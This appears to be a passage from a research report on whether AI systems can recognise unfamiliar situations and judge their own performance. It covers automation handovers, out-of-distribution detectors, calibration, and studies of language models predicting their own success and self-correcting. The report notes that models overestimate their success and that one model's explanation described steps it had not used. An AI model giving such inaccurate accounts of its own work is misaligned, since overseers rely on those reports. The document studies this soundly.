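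On Air France Flight 447, by contrast, the automatic system did what Johnson asks. In June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The flight computers detected that the readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. Valid readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea more than four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board. The co-pilots had taken over a flyable aircraft and had more time than the operator in the drone example, but French investigators found that they had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Other Airbus crews had kept control after similar sensor failures, so this kind of handover can succeed, but not every crew will recover even when the system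 detects the fault correctly.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work in which operators practise their skills, then returns control to them when something unusual happens and they need those skills most. A more reliable system can make this worse, because operators have to take over less often. Regular drills could compensate. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training for operators and commanders as well as technical staff.

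In combat, handing over to a human is least practical when events move fastest. Johnson and colleagues write that if time is very short, the system may have to make engagement decisions in a more automated mode. Cruz and colleagues note that a human in the loop slows the response. So if a missile of an unfamiliar type arrives fast, the system has reason to hand the decision to a human but little time to do so. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that favours a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, argues more generally that armed forces most need autonomy in conditions where AI models are most fragile, operators are most inclined to defer to them, and no human is in a position to intervene.

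Certification rules can encourage designers to add an operator who can't do much. Nagy and Miller explain that the Navy rates a software function as less critical if a human is involved. The lower rating exempts the function from detailed code inspection, which is impractical for machine learning. An "approve" button could therefore lower a system's rating without making it safer. Nagy and Miller see this danger and call final approval "meaningless" if the user has no confidence in how the algorithm is coping.

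They recommend examining, for each task, what the operator can observe, predict and direct. Their example is a delivery robot whose operator can check the recipient by eye, steer the robot, abort the mission or switch from machine learning to a conventional method. If the system could make that switch itself, it could fail safely without relying on human reaction time, provided the conventional method were good enough for the situation.

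Analyses of this kind help most if engineers do them early. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that defence projects often postpone feedback from operators until the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design, and that this commonly leads to confusing interfaces. If an operator has only 60 seconds to act, 20 seconds is too long to look for the right screen.

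### What Johnson took from earlier work

In her 2022 slides, Johnson cites Crowder and Friess's papers of 2011 and 2012, two papers by Varshney and two by Faria, but nothing by Schmill, Anderson or Perlis of the Maryland group. Crowder and Friess's influence is easiest to see in the phrase "locus of control" and probably also in "metacognitive memory". Their ideas resemble the Maryland group's, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since both groups started from research on human metacognition.

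Johnson's plan has no counterpart to the metacognitive loop's cycle of trying repairs and checking whether they worked. In the loop, asking a person for help is one of several possible responses. Johnson makes it the main one, but she pays much more attention to what can go wrong with the person. Johnson and colleagues include cases in which the AI system detects that its operator is tired, inattentive or misusing it. They don't explain who should take control when the system detects possible problems with both its operator and itself.

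## Can a system recognise that a situation is unfamiliar?

AI systems can often recognise inputs that look very different from their training data, but they are much worse at spotting new things that resemble familiar ones. A system using the metacognitive loop detects that something is new only after an expectation has failed. Most machine learning methods instead try to flag unfamiliar inputs before the system acts on them, by giving each input a score and checking whether it crosses a threshold.

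### The price of declining to answer

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed when a machine that sorts things into classes should decline to answer. Let an error cost 1 and declining cost t. If the machine's most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore decline when 1 − p is greater than t, which is the same as

p < 1 − t

Suppose a misread postcode costs £20 and paying a clerk to read it costs £2. Then t is 0.1, and the machine should decline whenever its top probability is below 0.9. If the clerk cost £12, t would be 0.6, and a machine that had narrowed a digit down to two candidates would never decline. The likelier candidate would have a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected cost of answering would be at most £10, which is less than the cost of the clerk.

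Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss if the probabilities are correct. It also assumes that the input belongs to one of the machine's classes. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs cannot give correct probabilities for an aeroplane, because its two probabilities have to add up to 1.

### Low confidence as a warning

The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. A neural network that classifies images gives each class k a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

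probability of class k = e^(z of class k) / sum of e^z over all classes

One detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this method on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

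Softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. The exponential exaggerates small differences, so scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give 88% for cat, while 4 and 0 give 98%. The probabilities also don't reflect how well any class fits, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −98 and −100 give the same 88% as 2 and 0.

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so ranking inputs by confidence separated digits from noise fairly well:

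| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Photographs in ten classes | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The confidence is badly calibrated, but it still discriminates. Discrimination is weakest for blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are.

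### Confident far from the data

A program's confidence needn't fall as inputs get farther from the training data, as the program that mistook a missile for a drone showed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence almost always ends up high when inputs are far enough away.

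In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input. If all the values of an input are multiplied by a growing number s, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate as s grows. Unless the scores of the two leading classes change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit. With two classes and a gap of 0.1 × s, confidence rises from 73% when s is 10 to 99.3% when s is 50 and 99.995% when s is 100.

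*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a proof that adding a specially designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, where the extra class comes to dominate the original ones. Pixel values have a fixed range, though, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from that data. For images, Hein and colleagues instead train the network to have low confidence on inputs far from its training data, and report that this hardly affects its accuracy or confidence on the original task. Neither method is aimed at the harder case of an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one.

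### Distance from the training data

A second family of detectors ignores the probabilities and looks at the network's features, the list of numbers in its next-to-last layer. Inputs of the same class usually have similar features. The detector records the average features μ of each class and a table Σ of how much the features vary, separately and together. For a new input with features f, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

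d² = smallest value, over all classes, of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ adjusts each difference from the class average for how much that feature normally varies. Suppose an input differs from the average by 5 on each of two uncorrelated features. If the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10, the first adds 25 to d² and the second adds only 0.25.

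*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this distance at every layer of the network and combines the results in a weighted sum. In a comparison that *E-ADDA* (2022) reprints, the method was 95.75% accurate, against 85.06% for softmax confidence and 91.08% for ODIN, which improves on softmax by slightly altering the input and rescaling the scores. But fitting the weights requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, or stand-ins for them, and the inputs a detector receives in use may be quite different.

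In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this weakness is fundamental. Training only encourages a network to learn features that help it separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require knowing what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

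Even when the network has learned useful features, the detector has no way to identify which ones to use. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Li and colleagues chose the feature directions that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar images. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made the detector worse on others, so a designer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the system would receive.

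Li and colleagues similarly object that softmax confidence measures doubt about which familiar label to give. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse can leave a network unsure between two labels even though both objects are familiar. Softmax confidence separated photographs like this from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Likelier than the training images

A density model seems to offer a direct way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It learns, without labels, how probable each possible input is. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could use such a model to refuse inputs with a low probability.

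Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on several types of model. They trained one, called Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured how likely it rated photographs of house numbers. They expressed the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier image:

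| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles, used in training | 3.386 |
| Animals and vehicles, new | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images. The gap in log-likelihood between the house numbers and new images of animals and vehicles was about 3,300 bits per image, or just over one bit for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. The effect also appeared when they trained a model on images of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. They attribute the effect partly to how pixel values vary in the two sets of images.

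A biased coin shows how the most likely outcome can also be very strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that something had changed, because vastly more sequences have about 60 heads. A detector could check whether an input is typical rather than likely, but Li and colleagues point out that "typical" has several definitions and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

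A better density model may be a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. Detection depends on how likely an input is under unfamiliar conditions compared with familiar ones, and a density model estimates only how likely it is under familiar ones. In one experiment, researchers deliberately made a simple density model fit the features of ImageNet photographs less well, and its detection of unfamiliar images improved.

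### What familiar examples can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, can get as close as desired to the best result its kind of model can achieve, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable if those combinations are unrestricted.

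The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a machine has been trained to recognise apples and will also encounter tomatoes, which it has never seen. One apple in ten and one tomato in ten look identical to its camera. If 1% of the fruit it encounters are tomatoes, it makes fewer mistakes by accepting the ambiguous fruit as apples, but if 90% are tomatoes, it makes fewer by rejecting them. The training data contain only apples, so the machine can't learn from them which policy is right.

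*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility result to AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, so not knowing this share only partly explains the impossibility.

Detection can be unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. The 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues covers cases with three properties:

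1. For every possible input, some setting of the model would flag it as unfamiliar.
2. The model's flexibility has a finite limit, in a technical sense called VC dimension.
3. There is no limit to how many different inputs the model can accept as familiar.

Many unseen inputs lie between any two training examples, and the examples alone don't show whether those inputs are familiar. Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detecting unfamiliar ones is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee probably has little practical value.

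Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that designers need different detectors for different settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of training examples needed may vary from case to case. Even then, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates them, a system can tell them apart by accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example.

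Suppose a freezer's normal temperatures run from −20 to −16 °C, and every faulty reading is more than 1 degree outside this range. A system with only three training readings, at −19.5, −18 and −16.5, can then detect every fault by flagging any reading more than 1 degree from all three. It will raise no false alarms, because every normal temperature is within 1 degree of a training reading. This rule depends on the gap between normal and faulty readings, which someone has to know about or assume. There may be no such gap between a new breed of dog and the breeds in the training data.

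### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is usually a means of avoiding errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should therefore test runtime monitors on whether they catch wrong answers. Like the X-ray program, a system can misjudge a familiar input and handle an unfamiliar one well.

Their example of brightened photographs shows both. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after one increase in brightness and 55.2% after a larger one. It isn't clear at which point the images stop being familiar. Suppose the network sees 10,000 original images and 10,000 with the smaller increase, and a perfect detector rejects all the brightened ones. The detector catches 1,960 errors but also discards 8,040 correct answers, and it misses the 630 errors on the originals.

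Guérin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, and others contained pictures that were distorted or altered to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector. New kinds of object are the most favourable case for the detector, because every answer the network gives on them is wrong. In at least half of the tests with new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share with distorted or altered pictures.

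They also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently at finding unfamiliar images than at finding errors, so a designer who relied on the ranking for unfamiliar images could choose the wrong monitor.

One remedy from Guérin and colleagues follows from the same idea. Engineers usually build a monitor's model of normal inputs from all the training data, including images that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out, one monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no extra false alarms.

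Testing how well a monitor detects errors requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for brightened photographs but hard to get for situations nobody has anticipated. A warning that such a situation is unfamiliar can still be useful, because it identifies cases where the system's past success rate may no longer apply.

### When most alarms are false

False alarms can outnumber real ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as they can when failures are rare. If a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 inputs it will flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. Under 2% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1%.

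Real detectors often do worse. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet and set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images caused false alarms. Detectors based on the models' scores or probabilities missed over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. In the example, such a detector would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, and fewer than 1 in 125 of its alarms would be correct.

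A high AUROC can hide this problem. In a test on photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting a network's errors, which were 5% of its answers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged across thresholds, was only 0.43. Random alarms would have scored 0.05.

The same false alarm rate is easier to tolerate when the target is more common. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are active during training and flags inputs that produce a new pattern. On traffic signs, it flagged 4.58% of inputs even when conditions had not changed. The network had misclassified 54.54% of the flagged signs. Those errors alone made up about 2.5% of all inputs, 25 times the rate of unfamiliar inputs in the example.

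If an unfamiliar situation lasts long enough, a system can also wait for repeated alarms. Suppose it checks each situation three times and acts only if the detector raises an alarm every time. If the alarms were independent, it would catch about 86 of the 100 unfamiliar situations and raise only about 12 false alarms. In practice they rarely are, because a camera that misreads a shadow in one frame will probably misread it in the next. Waiting also uses time that an operator may need.

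### Does more data or a larger model help?

Li and colleagues examined several proposed improvements, and each helped only in some conditions or had a cost.

One method is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the tests. But it lowered the network's accuracy on distorted versions of familiar objects by more than 10%, because the network also gave low-confidence predictions for images it should have recognised.

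Another approach is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

A third method trains several networks and measures their disagreement. One weakness is that more familiar data make the networks agree more, even about inputs that none of them has seen. Li and colleagues showed a similar effect with a statistical approximation of this method, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

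Larger models with broader training do perform better, and Li and colleagues recommend such training for anyone who uses a classifier as a detector. But progress is slow on difficult cases. They trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv2, one of the largest image models they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. The classifier's training included examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, yet it still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their classifier could only draw straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

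Systems that combine images and language also lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 86.7% on familiar images, 74.9% on one set of unfamiliar images and 58.9% on a harder set, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Google's Gemini scored 57.0% on the harder set, and 68.9% when it reasoned step by step before answering. These scores don't measure whether the models recognised the images as unfamiliar, because a model could do that and still answer wrongly.

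### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Detectors can fail on text even when the training data are known. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2019, after it was trained on a set of sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on BART's uncertainty, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, also accepted over 92% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and over 95% from another, where random alarms would have done about as well.

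The first collection, SNLI, uses the same task with sentences based on photo captions. BART may well have labelled many of those pairs correctly, in which case failing to recognise them as unfamiliar did little harm. In the second, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. BART's three labels don't fit that task, so failing to recognise the difference matters more.

Evidence about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is less direct. Before practice, MUSE was poor at predicting its own success on unfamiliar household chores. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) concludes that current systems have a limited ability to recognise uncertainty and detect failures in their own reasoning. It is a narrative survey of other people's work, so it doesn't show how often an agent fails to notice that a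 task is new.

Even defining what such a test should measure is hard for today's large language models. A photograph of a frog is clearly unfamiliar to a program trained only on photographs of cats and dogs. A language model trained on much of the public internet has no comparable list of classes, and outsiders usually can't inspect its training data.

Suppose a user asks a model to play chess on a board with nine columns and a piece that moves like a knight but can't capture. The model's training data includes a great deal about chess, and perhaps about this variant. If "unfamiliar" means that the exact text was absent from that data, a monitor would flag nearly every long request. If it means that the topic was absent, the monitor would flag almost nothing, and would miss this game even if the model couldn't play it. A useful definition has to fall between these two and specify which differences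 matter. An agent has the same difficulty on a company's computer network, where every command is standard but the combination of machines may be unique.

A language model's own probabilities aren't enough to tell whether a text is unfamiliar, because the model can assign a high probability to strange text. For example, a page that repeats one sentence fifty times soon becomes easy to predict, though few real documents look like that.

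Image researchers have a version of this problem too. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images in a mathematical sense, and they infer that only the training images are unambiguously familiar. They also mention an alternative definition, under which a set of inputs counts as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. This definition would also work for language models. A tax adviser could require 95% accuracy, test a model on 200 questions about a new country's tax law, and treat the whole subject as unfamiliar if it got 30 wrong. But the definition applies to sets of questions with known answers, so it can't classify a single new question.

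## Can a system judge how well it is performing?

Most language models in recent tests could tell their successes from their failures somewhat better than chance, but they overestimated how often they would succeed. They can also correct some of their own mistakes. It is less clear whether they do any of this by reading their own internal states, because a model can infer much of the same information from the question.

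A student may expect to get a question on medieval tax law wrong because she remembers missing the lecture, or because she can see that the question is hard. Anyone who read the question could see that it is hard. Researchers say that a system has privileged access if it can use information about itself that isn't available from the input alone. A guess based on the question may be good enough for deciding when to ask for help, but it stops working when the system's abilities change in a way that can't be seen from the question, for example when a software update damages its arithmetic.

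### Confidence in an answer already given

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers that mean Canberra, but split it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so that no single wording has a high probability.

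In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates, called P(True), gave encouraging results on a range of tasks. They improved when the model saw many of its own answers to a question before judging one of them. Larger models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format.

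A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models trained on human feedback can state calibrated percentages, as Ackerman (2025) notes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

The formula for expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

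Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 55% | 12 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The error is 0.08, but it depends on how the answers are grouped. With all 100 answers in one group, average confidence is 81%, accuracy is 75% and the error is 0.06, because the underconfidence in the last row cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Two models' errors are therefore comparable only if the researchers grouped the answers the same way.

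Discrimination matters more for deciding which answers to check. Ackerman tested it on models whose token probabilities are available. The probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 (chance) and 0.75. Models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, put nearly all their probability on one option, so there was little variation to learn from.

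A model could produce any of these scores without privileged access to its own internal states. Another model could judge whether the answer is true by reading it alongside the question, and anyone could count how many of ten sampled answers agree.

### Predicting success before trying

A system that judges its work only after finishing detects any failure too late to prevent it. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. The models predicted well, but their calibration was poor on new kinds of task.

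Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how models' predictions of their own success affect their decisions. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results may not hold for models released since. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had it attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by their chance of solving them better than random guessing would. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

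In the second experiment, a model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a hypothetical $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and it was shown the result before the next contract. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

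Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on a contract where its real chance is 40%. The estimate implies an average gain of 60 cents, but the model will lose 20 cents on average. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were sensible given their estimates, since they accepted contracts fairly consistently when the estimate was above some threshold. The models earned too little because their estimates were too high.

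The threshold also shows how much a model avoids losses. At the threshold probability p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value the model's choices imply for having w dollars. If gains and losses counted equally, p would be 0.5. If p were 0.6 at a balance of zero (an invented figure), losing a dollar would count 1.5 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and a modest drop in their estimates made them decline many more contracts.

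Some models used the feedback well. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to rank the tasks improved only slightly.

A model can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if its ranking of them stays the same. In a hypothetical set of 100 contracts, a model can solve 50, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, so accepting them all earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it rates most likely to succeed, and it can solve 32 of those, it earns $14. But even after experience, every model tested still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

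In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. Each could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the work progressed, but only GPT 4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Later it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and the improvement disappeared. Reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they act or answer, did no better than the others.

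### Self-knowledge or a guess at difficulty?

These results don't show where the estimates come from. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could have done well just by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general.

Ackerman designed a game to separate self-knowledge from judgements of difficulty. A model sees a question and must either answer it or pass it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions it has seen. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should pass its teammate the ones it is likely to get wrong itself. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, and could therefore check whether it passed the right ones to its teammate.

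A model could also play this game by passing on questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables can predict. These included the question's topic, length and human difficulty rating and, for some models, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed a relation between their earlier results and their decisions, but it was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. A second measure replaced correctness with the model's uncertainty when it first answered, calculated as entropy:

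entropy = −(sum over options of p × log₂ p)

With four options, entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one of them and 2 if all four are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This correlation is a fairer test of whether a model uses its internal signal, because it doesn't penalise the model when the signal is inaccurate.

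Models often relied on misleading cues. Several passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, even though they had done better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman could remove only the cues that were measured. A model might also have learned in training that it is bad at, say, chemistry. If it recalled this, it would be using knowledge about itself without monitoring its current state.

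Judging difficulty is no help in Ackerman's other game. The model sees a question it has answered before and learns, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. Without seeing that answer, it must give a different one, so it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the first response had supposedly been lost. The score is

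(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, choosing an implausible option or behaving more erratically. Among the models whose probabilities Ackerman could examine, these strategies did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either multiple-choice set.

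Another control compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to make both kinds of prediction, and the models predicting themselves did better. Song and colleagues objected that a model predicts any similar model well, and they found no further advantage when it predicts itself, as Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

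Lindsey also describes a case study of how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. The mechanism that recognises a name appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. So a model could recognise a name and start a confident answer, then have no facts to retrieve.

### Finding and fixing one's own mistakes

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and sometimes they did worse after the review.

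Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate, because it may change correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If its review fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, it ends up with 77 correct. This is the Maryland group's trade-off between useful responses and false alarms, and it gets harder to manage as models improve. If the review fixes a quarter of all errors, this model's accuracy falls when more than 6.25% of its right answers are spoiled. For a model that gets 95 questions right, the limit is about 1.3%.

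Later evidence is more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written working of open-weight models, then let the models continue. This is like changing "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 112" halfway through a calculation. Models from several families often recovered, sometimes acknowledging the error and sometimes correcting it without comment. Even models without special training for long reasoning did this. Silver and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models amplify an ability that ordinary models already have.

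The two results are compatible. A model may notice a planted error more easily than one of its own, because the planted error is often something it would have been unlikely to write. Silver and colleagues' models also corrected the working before committing to an answer, whereas Huang and colleagues' models reviewed answers they had already given.

Reasoning models aren't necessarily good judges of their own performance, even though they may revise their working several times before they answer. In Barkan and colleagues' software tasks, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting success. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, couldn't detect how long its reasoning was. They also cite evidence that written reasoning often doesn't match the final answer in settings where models are bad at telling their right answers from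 their wrong ones.

Correction with outside feedback is a different task. Suppose a model writes a program to find the median of a list, and a test shows that it returns 3 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, when the correct answer is 2.5. The failed test reveals the error and suggests its cause, which is that the program doesn't average the two middle numbers. In the terms of the metacognitive loop, the test completes the "note" step, and the model only has to assess the anomaly and choose a repair. If the model then fixes the program, this is good evidence that it can repair code, but little evidence of whether it would have detected the fault without the test.

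Feedback is also less independent when the model writes its own tests. If it assumes that "03/04" means 4 March when the user meant 3 April, its tests will probably contain the same assumption, and the program will pass them. The agents in the software experiment stayed overconfident even though they could run commands and Python code throughout.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

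A model's account of how it reached an answer may be wrong even when the answer is right. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One mechanism it used detected that the sum was near 92, but the model's explanation left this out and described steps it hadn't used.

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether models can report their activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. They borrowed the design from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it:

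1. The researchers give a model short first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour.
2. They choose a direction in the space of possible activations and measure how far each sentence moves the model along it.
3. They label each sentence 1 or 0 according to this measurement.
4. They show the model examples of sentences with their labels, then ask it to label a new one.

The models improved as they saw more examples. They did best when the chosen direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and they did better on directions that accounted for more of the variation in their activations. But they fell well short of the theoretical best. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

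The models could also shift their activations towards a requested label. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the model wrote its own. A model that writes its own sentence can shift its activations just by choosing suitable words.

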